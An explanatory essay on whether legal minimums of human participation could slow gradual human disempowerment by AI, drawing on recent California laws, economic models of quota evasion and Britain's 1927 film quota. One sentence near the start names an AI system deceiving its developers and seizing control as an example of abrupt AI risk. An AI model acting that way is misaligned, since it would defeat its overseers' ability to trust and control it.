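# Would required human shares in markets full of AI slow gradual human disempowerment?

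## What is gradual disempowerment, and what is a human share?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. It could happen through ordinary decisions alone, as firms, governments and audiences choose machines over people because the machines are cheaper or better. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk instead concerns abrupt events, such as a terrorist building a weapon with AI's help or a system deceiving its developers and then seizing control.

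One proposed way to slow gradual disempowerment is a human share, a legal minimum of human participation in a market or process. A few such laws exist, but nearly all are too new to have a track record. For about a century, however, governments have set similar minimums for domestic films, songs and television programmes, and those rules produced both real industries and a good deal of evasion.

### The argument

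Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea of gradual disempowerment and gave the fullest defence of it in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They first circulated the argument in January 2025 and published a version at a leading machine learning conference that July.

The argument about gradual disempowerment starts from the claim that modern institutions treat people tolerably well partly because the institutions could not run without them. Firms needed workers, governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and songs and stories needed people to invent them and pass them on. Kulveit goes further in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025), arguing that people's usefulness accounts for most of whatever alignment there is between civilisation and human interests.

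AI then offers a substitute for people in one role after another. A firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty pays more than its rivals and loses business to them, and ministries and publishers face similar pressure. Nobody has to intend the overall result. Once people are no longer necessary, little keeps the pursuit of profit, attention or national security tied to human welfare. More capable machines also pursue those goals harder, including where they already conflicted with what people wanted.

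The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that earn money without workers can spend some of it on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to regain what they lost in the labour market. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible, even if no AI system seeks power.

### Explicit control and the pull of being needed

The argument depends on a distinction between two ways people influence large systems. They exercise explicit control on purpose, mainly by voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit control takes no deliberate effort, because an institution that relies on people has to keep them alive, able and reasonably willing to do what it needs.

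In the economy, people exercise explicit control over a company when they refuse to buy from it. They also have implicit influence as workers, because a company that cannot run without its staff must offer wages and conditions that keep them, whether or not its managers care about them. After automation, people can still refuse to buy, but those without wages have little spending to withhold.

Audiences control culture explicitly when they choose what to watch. People also control it implicitly, because those who make a culture have to live by it, and beliefs that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay otherwise critical of the argument, accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint ends once human labour is obsolete.

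Citizens control the state explicitly through elections. They also have implicit influence, because a government that needs people to pay income tax, enlist and staff its offices must keep the support of enough of them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, with automated offices and police, could withstand a general strike.

Constitutions protect people's votes, but nothing comparable protects their usefulness. The most contestable step in the argument is the forecast that votes and purchases would lose influence once institutions no longer depended on people.

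*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that forecast, at least for some people. It argues that humans own the capital, so all income flows to human owners if AI systems earn no wages, and governments can tax the wages if they do. Rich owners would remain the customers for culture. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and few enough rivals to strike a bargain with. The essay therefore expects either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. Its guess is that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely.

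These are self-described rough notes, but they make a good objection to the claim that all of humanity loses out. The objection is much less reassuring for people who live on wages, and most human shares would cover those people. Another point in the essay challenges human shares more directly. Well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people, and if so, a rule that kept people in place after strong evidence of alignment would do harm. On that view, a human share is worth having, if at all, only until that evidence exists. Kulveit and colleagues also regard limits on AI as a stopgap.

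### Five things a human share can count

A law that requires a minimum human share has to specify what is being measured, and much of what the law can achieve depends on that choice. For example, a requirement that a music streaming service be "30 per cent human" could mean at least five things.

| What the rule counts | What 30 per cent would mean | What the service could still do |
|---|---|---|
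| Jobs or hours | People fill 30 per cent of posts, or work 30 per cent of the hours | Give them trivial tasks |
| Works | People made 30 per cent of the tracks in the catalogue | Never recommend those tracks |
| Spending | 30 per cent of revenue goes to human musicians | Pay a handful of stars |
| Audience reached | Music by people gets 30 per cent of listening time | Fill that time with old recordings |
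| Votes or approvals | People cast 30 per cent of the votes on what to promote | Outvote them |

A spending obligation is a rule that fixes spending but not the share of output. A work's exposure is the audience it reaches, as distinct from the minutes or slots it fills. The number of works and their exposure can differ widely. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes three ways in which AI displaces people in culture: as producers, as the selectors who decide what spreads, and as the conversation partners with whom people work out what they believe. A minimum number of human-made works addresses only production. It leaves selection to recommendation software, and quotas on catalogues or playlists don't cover conversations, such as those of someone who argues about politics with a chatbot every evening.

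California has recently enacted human shares of two of these kinds. Assembly Bill 2148, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 June 2026, sets a human share of jobs. According to CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), it requires every employee and contractor in a public school, including teachers, principals, nurses and social workers, to be a "natural person", the legal term for a human being. The required share is therefore 100 per cent. But the bill sets no minimum number of jobs, so a district could comply with fewer teachers who each supervise more software.

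Under California's Senate Bill 947, signed on 30 September, an employer may not discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system, and if the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information (summarised in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). This is a human review rule, which requires a person to approve, or be able to change, a decision that a machine has prepared.

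Another California law from the same week gives local newsrooms a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). A newsroom with eight reporters would collect $145,000. If it replaced them all with software, it would lose the money but break no law, so the credit is a subsidy rather than a human share.

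Votes differ from the other units because they have thresholds. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse power through decisive coalitions, groups of participants that can settle an outcome by acting together. If AI systems hold two seats on a five-member committee that decides by simple majority, the three people can still settle any question among themselves. If AI systems hold three seats, they can settle every question, although people still have 40 per cent of the votes. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions themselves for high-stakes domains such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure.

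Whatever the unit, a minimum tends to become a maximum as well. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that divides a task between people and AI so as to minimise cost, after an allowance for the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to reputation. Write *h* for the human cost, *a* for the AI cost and *w* for the fraction of the task that people do. The total is

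*wh* + (1 − *w*)*a*.

If *a* is smaller than *h*, every cut in *w* saves money, so the organisation cuts *w* to zero, or to the legal floor if there is one. With a human cost of $100, an AI cost of $20 and a floor of 30 per cent, the task costs $44 instead of $20, and the human share stays at 30 per cent. This assumes that people and machines are straight substitutes within a task. Where they make each other more productive, the organisation might keep more people than the law requires.

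Human shares also matter to a dispute about how realistic gradual disempowerment is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of it include only feedback that makes matters worse. They depict societies that slide towards catastrophe without organised opposition, which in his view fits badly with the history of technology. California's laws are some evidence for him. Unions sponsored Senate Bill 947 against the opposition of the state's Chamber of Commerce, and won a year after Newsom had vetoed an earlier version. But the schools bill was weakened before it passed. Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that it began as broad restrictions on educational technology in both schools and universities, and that legislators cut it down over worries about how anyone would implement it. It is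 still unclear whether the kind of rule that survives the legislature changes anything.

### Why cultural quotas are the nearest precedent

We can't answer that question from the new laws yet. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, presents the September package as "first-in-the-nation", so there are no results from earlier rules of this kind. Older evidence has to come from minimums that protected other groups.

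A cultural quota requires a minimum share of what is broadcast, screened or offered to be domestic or in the national language. Britain imposed one on films in 1927, and other countries later imposed them on cinema, radio and television. Many of these quotas lasted long enough for researchers to see what firms did once they had got used to them.

The economics are similar too. A film made for a large home market can sell abroad for little more than the price of another copy, so a local producer who must recover a film's whole cost from a small audience struggles to compete. Banerjee and colleagues give AI the same cost structure, with a large fixed training cost that shrinks per use as use grows, plus a running cost. In both cases the law requires a business to buy a set amount of something it would rather not.

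Governments used cultural quotas to protect employment, but also to keep their citizens involved in the stories and songs around them. People fear losing a similar role to AI. Hiring quotas and human review rules are better precedents for jobs and approvals, but most are newer or aim at fairness between groups of people rather than at keeping people in the process.

### From a rule to influence

A human share slows gradual disempowerment only if firms or agencies obey the rule, the people it counts do real work, institutions depend on that work, and that dependence gives people influence.

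Compliance is usually the easiest to observe, though less so in creative fields. An inspector can count teachers but will struggle to tell whether a person wrote a song. Canada faces this difficulty with its new requirement that the programmes it counts as Canadian have human creators.

Token compliance becomes a problem when the required human share is a share of real work. A firm complies in this way when it meets the letter of a rule at the lowest cost without achieving the rule's purpose. For example, a manager who confirms forty automated dismissals in an hour may satisfy a rule requiring human review without reviewing any of them. A share of real work could also fail in a less obvious way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the people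 in those teams mostly pass on what the assistant produces, the work could drift away from human values even though people still hold every paid job.

A related worry is that people may lose the skill to do real work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated a rule under which 100 agents had to do a fixed fraction of their tasks without AI. Human capability settled at 0.159 on the model's scale with no rule and at 0.305 with one AI-free day in a five-day week, still below the 0.5 that the paper treats as the threshold for resilience. These figures depend on assumptions about how skill fades and don't measure any actual workforce, but they suggest that a modest minimum of human work could preserve some skill, though too little for resilience.

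Dependence is harder to create by law than either of these. A simple test is to ask what would stop if the people in question stayed at home for a week. A school depends on its teachers if lessons would stop without them. If an employer would only face a fine, its workers' leverage comes from the statute and lasts only as long as the statute does. Kulveit and his co-authors' original argument was about the first kind of dependence, which didn't come from a law and so couldn't be removed by repealing one.

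Even when an employer really needs people, they may have little influence over it. They can use that need to win wages, conditions or a say in decisions if they can organise, strike or withhold a signature. Scattered workers often can't do this, because the employer can replace them one at a time even though it needs them as a group.

We therefore have to judge the evidence on any human share separately for each link in the chain. Everyone can comply with a quota while the people it counts do no real work, and a quota can keep an industry busy without giving its members any more say than they had before.

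The comparison with cultural quotas has one large weakness. A domestic film industry can catch up with its foreign rival as directors learn, studios grow and audiences come to like local stars, and the protection may one day become unnecessary. People may instead fall further behind AI every year. Banerjee and colleagues consider a case in which AI costs never rise and human costs stay fixed. Once giving a task wholly to AI is the cheapest option, it remains the cheapest. They also allow for workers who retrain or redesign their tasks, so the gap need not widen in every occupation. Where it does widen, keeping a human share becomes more expensive and evading the rule becomes more profitable.

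## How do firms respond to a quota?

A firm's response to a quota depends largely on its profit gap, which is how much more it earns from a unit it prefers than from one that counts towards the quota. An invented example shows how the gap affects what a firm buys and when it starts to cheat. Economists' fuller models of broadcasting quotas also include listeners, advertisers and record companies.

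### A platform with 100 slots

Suppose a music platform has 100 slots to fill. It earns 10 from each foreign song and 6 from each domestic one, so the profit gap, *d*, is 4. Without a quota, the platform fills every slot with foreign songs and earns 1,000. A 30 per cent quota forces it to replace 30 of them with domestic songs. It loses 4 on each replacement, so the quota costs it 120.

The platform may already carry some domestic hits because they earn as much as the foreign songs. If it has 20, the quota forces only ten swaps and costs 40. If it has 30 or more, the quota costs nothing and is not binding, because the platform would have met it anyway. A regulator may therefore report full compliance with a quota that has no effect.

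The gap can widen even if domestic songs get no worse. If foreign songs come to earn 14, *d* rises to 8 and the same quota costs 240. Under a human share, firms would prefer the AI-made unit, and lower production costs alone could open a gap. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models creators on a platform and assumes that making a work by hand has a positive cost while generating one with AI costs nothing. A platform that captured part of that saving would prefer the AI track even if listeners liked both equally.

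### When cheating pays

The platform could also pass off a foreign song as domestic, for example by adding a local co-writer who wrote nothing. Say this costs *f* per song, inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. A faked song then earns 10 − *f* − *pF* on average, while an honest domestic song earns 6. Faking pays if the first figure is larger, which means

*d* > *f* + *pF*.

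With a faking cost of 1, a 10 per cent chance of detection and a fine of 20, the expected cost of cheating is 3. That is less than the gap of 4, so the platform cheats. If inspectors double their detection rate to 20 per cent, the expected cost rises to 5 and the platform complies. But if foreign songs later earn 14, the gap grows to 8 and cheating is profitable again. To stop it, inspectors would have to catch more than 35 per cent of fakes, or the government would have to raise the fine.

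The condition assumes that the firm cares only about average profit and can lose nothing beyond the fine. Broadcasters could often lose more. Canadian television stations had to comply with local content rules to get an operating licence, as Bernier notes in *Local Content Requirements for Film, Radio, and Television*, and few owners would risk a licence to save money on a drama series. An online platform that needs no licence has less to lose by missing a quota.

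*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a similar decision by creators whom a platform requires to label AI-made work. Viewers value labelled work less, so a creator gains by hiding the AI if the platform's detector misses it. If the detector catches it, the creator pays a penalty and loses viewers' trust. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening, then to no enforcement. The platform takes a cut of creators' revenue, so it has little reason to suppress AI work that earns well. A government that relied on platforms to police a human share could expect them to enforce it less as AI improves.

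### The cheapest unit that counts

Better policing does not make a firm that follows the rule do more than the rule requires. Suppose the platform can also fill its quota with old domestic recordings, which earn 8 because they already have an audience. The rule counts an old recording and a new song as one unit each. The table compares the platform's options, with faking at its higher expected cost of 5 per song.

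| How the platform fills 30 quota slots | Cost if a foreign song earns 10 | Cost if a foreign song earns 14 |
|---|---|---|
| New domestic songs, earning 6 | 120 | 240 |
| Old domestic recordings, earning 8 | 60 | 180 |
| Foreign songs passed off as domestic | 150 | 150 |

The platform starts with old recordings, switches to fakes when the gap widens, and never buys the new songs. If the government wanted new music, using old recordings is token compliance, although it breaks no rule. The best-known real case is the "quota quickies", cheap films that companies made to satisfy Britain's 1927 law.

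A government could stop counting old recordings toward the quota. That works in the first column, because new songs at 120 are cheaper than fakes at 150. In the second column, the platform cheats either way. So a tighter definition helps only while the gap is smaller than the expected cost of cheating.

Firms can also move into output that the quota doesn't cover. The European Union's television quota excludes news, sport and game shows. If sport earned our platform 9 a slot, each slot it moved from foreign songs to sport would cost it 1 but save it 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, by shrinking the total on which the 30 per cent is due. Grin and Hennis-Pierre, whose 1997 article Bernier discusses, reported that European stations replaced foreign drama with such programmes. Bernier finds their analysis too brief, and adds that regulators in Australia, Canada and South Africa corrected their rules when they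 noticed avoidance.

### Paying the penalty instead

Some firms will miss the quota and accept the consequences. Suppose the platform owes a flat penalty of 150 if it falls short by any amount. It will comply with a 30 per cent quota, which costs it 120, but it will pay the penalty rather than meet a 40 per cent quota, which would cost 160. Once it pays, it has no reason to carry any domestic songs, so raising the quota from 30 to 40 per cent cuts their share from 30 per cent to zero.

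*The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2022) finds this pattern in a model of car manufacturing. The North American trade agreement exempts a car from tariffs only if enough of its parts come from the region. In the paper's example, a Canadian assembler buys local engines to qualify but imports its transmissions from Japan. If a stricter rule also requires local transmissions, the assembler may pay the tariff instead and import its engines too. Some firms stop complying at lower requirements than others, so regional sourcing rises with the requirement up to a point and then falls.

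Their estimates of where that point lies have changed more than their reasoning. The 2022 version of the paper estimated that the stricter 75 per cent rule, which took effect in 2020, raises employment by 1.2 per cent. In a later version, Head and colleagues separate cars from trucks and find that the rule reduces car employment in all three member countries if assembly plants stay where they are. Tariffs on cars are low, so firms can cheaply pay them instead of complying with the rule.

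### Airtime and audience

Reserving airtime for local music serves a cultural policy only if people listen to it. Richardson's *Cultural quotas in broadcasting I* (2004) models two commercial radio stations that each choose a mix of local and international music. Listeners' preferred mixes are spread evenly from all local to all international. Listeners dislike advertisements, and they can switch between the stations to get a mix they like. Without a quota, one station plays 95 per cent local music and the other 5 per cent, and half the music people hear is local.

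The companion paper, Richardson's *Cultural quotas in broadcasting II* (2004), adds the quota. When it is set at 62 per cent, the local station plays only local music and the international station plays exactly the minimum. Local music then takes up 81 per cent of airtime but only about 74 per cent of listening, because about two-thirds of listening goes to the international station, which now suits more people with tastes in the middle. Exposure to local music therefore grows by less than its airtime does.

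Domestic listening still grows in Richardson's model, but the model assumes that everyone keeps the radio on. Bekkali and Beghin (2005), in *The Economics of Domestic Cultural Content Protection in Broadcasting*, let people do something else with their time. Someone who listens for ten hours a week at 30 per cent domestic hears three hours of domestic music. If a 50 per cent quota leads that person to listen for only five hours, they hear two and a half. Bekkali and Beghin show that a quota can reduce domestic listening when listeners respond strongly to what is on, much prefer foreign material and have good alternatives for their time.

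The internet made those alternatives better. *Peer to peer file sharing and cultural trade protectionism* (2017) concludes that online sharing makes older forms of cultural protection inefficient, even when a government wants its citizens to consume more domestic work than they would choose to.

### Fewer genres, more bands

A station can meet a quota by playing the same domestic songs more often. Perona (2010), in *How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity*, explains why this might push out minority tastes. In his model, each genre has one domestic and one foreign title. Each listener cares about one genre, likes a mixture of its two titles, and tunes in only if the station plays enough of that genre. The station has limited airtime.

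A station with 100 plays a week can serve ten genres if the fans of each need ten plays, five domestic and five foreign. If a quota limits foreign music to 20 per cent, fans like the mixture less and need more plays to keep listening. Under the formula that Perona uses as an illustration, they need about 11, so the station can serve only nine genres and drops the least popular. Domestic plays rise from 50 to 80, but the number of domestic titles on air falls from ten to nine. Perona finds that competition between two stations doesn't remove this effect.

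The size of the effect depends heavily on the quota. If the rule allows 40 per cent foreign music instead of 20, the same formula gives a loss of only about 1 per cent of genres. That is far too little to explain the doubling of repetition on French stations that prompted Perona's paper. The loss would be larger if listeners saw domestic and foreign songs as poorer substitutes for each other.

Perona also holds the supply of music fixed, which leaves out the response that quotas are supposed to encourage. In *Faddists, enthusiasts and Canadian divas*, Richardson and Wilkie (2013) let new domestic bands choose whether to form and in which genre. A record company signs some of them, loses money on most and profits from those that succeed. Some listeners, the "faddists", buy only established artists, while "enthusiasts" also buy new domestic ones.

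In Richardson and Wilkie's model, a limit on foreign airtime makes success more lucrative for domestic bands, so more of them enter. They concentrate in the genres where foreign music was strongest, because the limit has the most effect there. A country may therefore get more musicians, who sound more like their foreign competitors. Even so, Richardson and Wilkie find that a quota that only just binds raises total welfare, because listeners gain more from the extra bands than they lose from reduced variety across genres.

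They are more sceptical of an added requirement to play new artists, such as the one France adopted. They find that it reduces listening time and gives record companies no extra reason to sign anyone. That result depends on their assumption that a single company signs all the new bands in a genre, so airtime for one newcomer takes sales from another on the same label. If rival labels competed to sign new bands, each would have more to gain from a new signing.

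Television quotas can aim to increase either the production or the viewing of certain programmes. Crampes and Hollander (2007), in *The Regulation of Audiovisual Content*, show that under plausible conditions, measures to increase the production of these programmes can shrink their audience, and quotas to increase the audience can reduce both production and viewing.

The results are less strange given that a channel can meet a percentage quota by cutting foreign programmes. A channel with 20 domestic and 80 foreign programmes can reach a 30 per cent domestic share by cutting the foreign programmes to 46, without commissioning anything. Subscribers who valued the dropped programmes may cancel, and they then stop watching the channel's domestic programmes too. With less revenue, the channel may also cut its domestic budget. If the quota were instead a fixed number of domestic hours, cutting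 foreign programmes would not help the channel meet it, though the quota could still drive subscribers away.

### Cultural value that markets do not price

Richardson's model also contains the main argument for quotas. People who listen to local music may benefit others, by keeping a language in use or giving strangers something in common. Nobody pays the listener or the station for these benefits, so the market supplies too little local music. Papandrea (1998) writes in *Protection of Domestic TV Programming* that many countries give such external benefits as their reason for regulating imported television.

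Richardson represents the benefit as a fixed value for each unit of local music that people hear. If the value is zero, every tightening of the quota lowers total welfare. Listeners gain up to a quota of about 62 per cent, because stations that are more alike carry fewer advertisements, but stations and advertisers lose more. If the value is high enough, every tightening raises welfare. For values in between, there is a best quota. Whether a quota raises welfare therefore depends on this value, which is very hard to measure.

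According to Bernier, critics object that the argument could justify protecting many other products. Bernier sides with the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, who replies that policymakers can go badly wrong if they ignore a value merely because they can't quantify it. Baker has a point, but a regulator can't use an unmeasured value to choose between a quota of 20 per cent and one of 60 per cent.

The argument also assumes that the audience grows and that the works counted toward the quota have cultural value. In the platform example, the quota costs 4 per slot. If listeners skip half of the protected songs, each song they hear must bring an outside benefit of 8 to cover that cost. Richardson and Wilkie, following the economist Andreu Mas-Colell, distinguish between protecting a national industry that produces culture and protecting the production of national culture. Bands that copy foreign styles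 help the industry but may do little for the culture. A government that required a human share would similarly have to decide whether it wanted to keep musicians employed or to keep human experience in the music.

Richardson describes a model by Francois and van Ypersele in which most people value Hollywood films about equally but differ widely over art-house ones, and every film has a fixed cost. Restricting Hollywood imports can give a domestic art-house film enough customers to cover its cost, and the people who love such films may gain more than everyone else loses. This requires an audience that cares strongly about the protected work and would pay for it.

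### Protection while an industry learns

The infant-industry argument justifies a quota as a temporary expense. Domestic producers are worse than foreign ones because they have had less practice, which they can't get while foreign work fills the market. Suppose a domestic song's earnings start at 6 and rise by 0.5 a year under the quota, closing the gap with foreign songs after eight years. The quota costs the platform 540 over that time, and the government can then repeal it without losing the domestic songs.

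But if foreign songs improve at the same rate, the gap stays at 4 and the quota costs 120 a year indefinitely. The argument holds only if the protected side learns faster than its rival. Firms must also buy work that teaches something, since a platform that meets its quota with old recordings trains nobody. Finally, there must be some reason producers can't borrow against their future success. A common one is that a studio pays to train a director who then leaves for a competitor.

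Another version of the argument is that audiences learn from a quota. They may not know how good local music is until the quota exposes them to it, after which they would choose it freely. Richardson mentions this possibility but notes that Canada's local content rules were by then over 40 years old. Their persistence doesn't refute the idea, since a government may keep a popular rule after it is no longer needed, but it shows how easily temporary protection becomes permanent.

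Firms also cannot overcome the disadvantage of a small home market through practice. Perona attributes this disadvantage partly to language barriers. *Content quotas*, a study of the European rules, explains that the directive that introduced the television quotas also tried to build a larger common market. If the disadvantage comes from market size, a quota has to last as long as the disadvantage, and its defenders need the argument from cultural value to justify the continuing cost.

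## What did Britain's 1927 film quota produce?

In 1914 about a quarter of the films shown in Britain were British. By early 1927 the share was about 5 per cent, and most of the rest came from the United States. British studios made 58 features in 1924 and 26 in 1926. The Board of Trade, the ministry that ran the quota, gave these estimates in evidence to the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films (1936). The government had appointed the committee to advise on what should follow the quota law when it expired.

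The United States had some 22,000 cinemas to Britain's 3,000, so Hollywood could spend far more on each film. American distributors also sold films in blocks, often before they were made. A cinema that wanted one hit had to book months of other films with it, which left few dates for British ones. Ministers worried that audiences were absorbing American ideas and that customers abroad were buying the American goods they saw on screen. After a voluntary scheme failed, Parliament passed the Cinematograph Films Act in December 1927.

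### What the Act required

The Act set separate quotas for distributors (called "renters" in the trade) and cinemas. British films had to make up a minimum share of the footage each distributor acquired each year and of the footage each cinema showed. For cinemas, a film counted again each time it ran.

Secondary sources disagree about the required percentages. The economic historian John Sedgwick (1995) writes in *The British Film Industry and the Market for Feature Films in Britain* that they reached 30 per cent by 1936, close to the actual British share of long-film footage that year. The schedule to the Act, which the Kinematograph Year Book (1935) reprinted, rises only to 20 per cent.

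| Quota year | Distributors (year to March) | Cinemas (year to September) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 1930 and 1931 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 1932 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 1933 | 15% | 12.5% |
| 1934 and 1935 | 17.5% | 15% |
| 1936 to 1938 | 20% | 20% |

Parliament later cut the cinemas' figure for 1938 to 15 per cent.

A film counted as British if a British subject or company made it, its studio scenes were shot in the British Empire, its scenario writer was British, and at least 75 per cent of its labour costs went to British subjects or people domiciled in the Empire. The maker could exclude one foreign actor's or producer's pay from that calculation. A company qualified as British if it was registered in the Empire and most of its directors were British, so a Hollywood firm could use a subsidiary to make films that counted as British. The scenario rule was meant to secure a British story and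 atmosphere, but critics replied that scenario writers were technicians who arranged scenes for a story somebody else had chosen.

Newsreels, travel films and advertisements did not count toward the quota, because distributors could otherwise have filled it with footage that needed little or no studio work. But the Act set no minimum cost and no test of quality, although MPs had raised the need for one while debating the bill.

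Enforcement was light, especially for cinemas. In the year to September 1936, 342 cinemas missed the quota and the Board of Trade prosecuted 13, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The next year it prosecuted three out of 279. In July 1937, one MP complained that courts had recently fined a large chain, Associated British Cinemas, five times, and that a magistrate had told the company its earnings from showing the American film would easily cover the fine.

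### Quota quickies

The American distributors had the widest profit gap. They existed to sell films that Hollywood had already paid for, and the Act required them to acquire British footage in proportion. The Board's witness, R. D. Fennelly, told the Departmental Committee he was certain that these distributors would make no films in Britain without the quota.

American distributors bought almost exactly as much British film as the law required. In the year to March 1935, MGM's British arm needed 89,000 feet and registered 89,000. Fox needed 69,000 and registered 69,000, and Universal needed 113,000 and registered the same amount to the nearest thousand. Gaumont-British, which owned studios and cinemas, needed 47,000 feet and registered 210,000. One American company, United Artists, went well beyond its quota because it distributed the films of two ambitious British producers.

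The cheapest way to fill the requirement was the "quota quickie", a film that a small British studio shot in a week or two at a price per foot, usually about £1. Witnesses told the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films that some quickies cost as little as 15 shillings (£0.75) a foot, while a £50,000 picture worked out at about £7 a foot. A 6,000-foot film, which lasted a little over an hour, would have cost £4,500 at the lower rate and £42,000 at the higher one.

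The quota counted footage, so a cinema got the same credit for showing a British film to ten people as to a thousand. By many accounts, managers met the quota by running quickies in the morning, when their cinemas were nearly empty, and kept the evenings for Hollywood films.

Quickies seem to have got worse as the quota rose. The cinema owners' association marked each new film out of ten, and a film with eight could serve as the main feature in most cinemas. In 1932–33, when distributors had to reach 15 per cent, 36 of the 79 British films from American-controlled distributors scored eight or more. In 1935, when the requirement was 20 per cent, only 16 of 97 did. The share for British distributors fell less, from 77 to 65 per cent. The Board presented these figures to the Departmental Committee and warned that the markers might have become stricter. Stricter marking alone would not explain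 why the American companies' films fell so much further.

Some distributors found films that cost even less. The Act counted films made anywhere in the Empire toward the quota, and over eight years distributors registered 70 long films made outside Great Britain, nearly all of them for foreign-controlled companies. Three that they registered in 1935–36, when every British cinema had sound, were old Indian silent films.

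### Low's verdict and Sedgwick's test

Rachael Low, the leading historian of early British cinema, judged in 1985 that the Act had failed. She wrote that production doubled in the 1930s, but that the increase consisted "almost entirely of cheap and inferior films", which did much to ruin the reputation of British films as a whole.

Sedgwick checked this against what audiences went to see. Nobody had published box-office figures for individual films in Britain, so he collected the programmes that about 90 cinemas in London's West End and in provincial cities ran from January 1932 to March 1938. He used them to build a popularity index, in which films scored higher for longer runs and for runs in cinemas with greater earning power.

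These were the country's grandest cinemas, so the sample might not have represented ordinary filmgoers. Sedgwick therefore traced 119 hits through cinemas in Bolton, Dover and west London. Films that did well in the grand cinemas later did well in the humbler ones. He concluded that perhaps 60 British films a year were popular.

These are the totals from his annual tables for films released from 1932 to 1937. A hit is a film among the 50 most popular of its year.

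| Studio | Films | Hits | Hits as a share of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGM (US) | 254 | 55 | 22% |
| Paramount (US) | 354 | 33 | 9% |
| Warners (US) | 332 | 18 | 5% |
| Gaumont-British and Gainsborough | 108 | 48 | 44% |
| London Films and linked companies | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| British and Dominions | 99 | 16 | 16% |
| British International Pictures | 108 | 4 | 4% |

Hollywood's seven largest studios still made just over half of the hits. But Gaumont-British and its partner Gainsborough, where Alfred Hitchcock made *The 39 Steps*, together had more hits than any studio except MGM, from fewer than half as many films. Warners' own British studio never had a film in the annual top 100.

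British and Dominions is the most revealing case because it made films for two kinds of customer under the same law. Its cheap quota films for Paramount did very poorly in the sample, while all 16 of its hits were among the more expensive films it made for United Artists. The company evidently had the skill to make popular films, but Paramount chose not to pay for it.

Sedgwick's index has a weakness that he partly concedes. It records what cinemas booked, and the law required cinemas to book some British films. Gaumont-British also owned the largest chain in the country, which is well represented in his sample. He answers that independent cinemas showed Gaumont-British's films too, and that a chain that forced unpopular films on its own screens would have lost customers. The record of British International Pictures supports his answer, because it also owned a large chain, yet its films did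 badly and its own cinemas did not always show them.

The cinema owners' marks give a similar number, with 72 of 183 British films receiving eight or more in 1935. By either count, roughly a third of British films could compete with Hollywood's, so Low's "almost entirely" is too strong. Sedgwick's finding also means that well over a hundred British films a year drew small audiences, and he agrees that the quota caused companies to make films they would not otherwise have made.

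### Studios, crews and directors

Distributors registered 128 British long films in the year to March 1929 and 212 in the year to March 1936. In the later year, producers paid £2.75 million for labour, and the Board guessed that total spending was £5 million or more. Companies rebuilt old studios and built new ones, and the Board thought the studios compared well technically with America's. Sedgwick adds that camera crews, make-up artists, set designers and others learned their jobs there. He credits this workforce with Britain's ability to produce entertainment and propaganda during the Second World War.

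Some filmmakers trained on quickies. Michael Powell, who later co-directed *The Red Shoes*, directed more than twenty films between 1931 and 1936, most of them made cheaply for the quota. Old recordings can fill a music quota, but the film quota's rules on labour and studio work meant that most quickies needed a new script, a studio and a mainly British crew, even when nobody cared about the result.

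The Act may not have caused all of the growth. Sound films arrived soon after it, and British audiences liked British voices. Fennelly called it a moot point whether the Act or sound had done more. Cinemas as a whole also showed far more British film than they had to, 25.5 per cent in 1934–35 against a required 15, according to figures in the Departmental Committee's evidence. The quota was therefore not binding for the average cinema, which suggests that it was not the only force, although the distributors' quota had helped to put those films on the market.

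The timing suggests that the Act did more than the arrival of sound to raise British film output. Output rose from 26 films in 1926 to 128 in the year to March 1929, before most British cinemas could play sound. The two counts may define a film differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise. Sound probably helped more in the 1930s, when it gave audiences a reason to want British films.

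### The slump of 1937

Money for British production ran out in 1937. Alexander Korda, the head of London Films, lost control of the large studio he had just built at Denham, and its new rival at Pinewood closed the following year. Julius Hagen, who had made dozens of quota quickies at Twickenham before moving to more prestigious films, went bankrupt.

Low blames uncertainty over the law that would replace the 1927 Act and a financial scandal around the producer Max Schach's group of companies. Sedgwick accepts both causes but puts more weight on the American market. Britain had about a third as many people and cinemas as the United States, so a film made on a Hollywood budget could rarely recover its costs there. Gaumont-British and British International Pictures both opened distribution offices in America and lost heavily. Investors had meanwhile lent speculatively to new companies, with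 little regard for whether their films made money.

Sedgwick's explanation fits the order of events better. Gaumont-British and Gainsborough had 13 hits among their 1934 releases but only four among their 1936 releases, before the scandal broke. The total number of British films did not fall at first. The President of the Board of Trade told Parliament in December 1938 that distributors had registered 225 long films in the year to March 1937 and 228 in the next. The crash apparently hurt ambitious producers well before it affected the quickies, which American distributors still needed to meet the quota.

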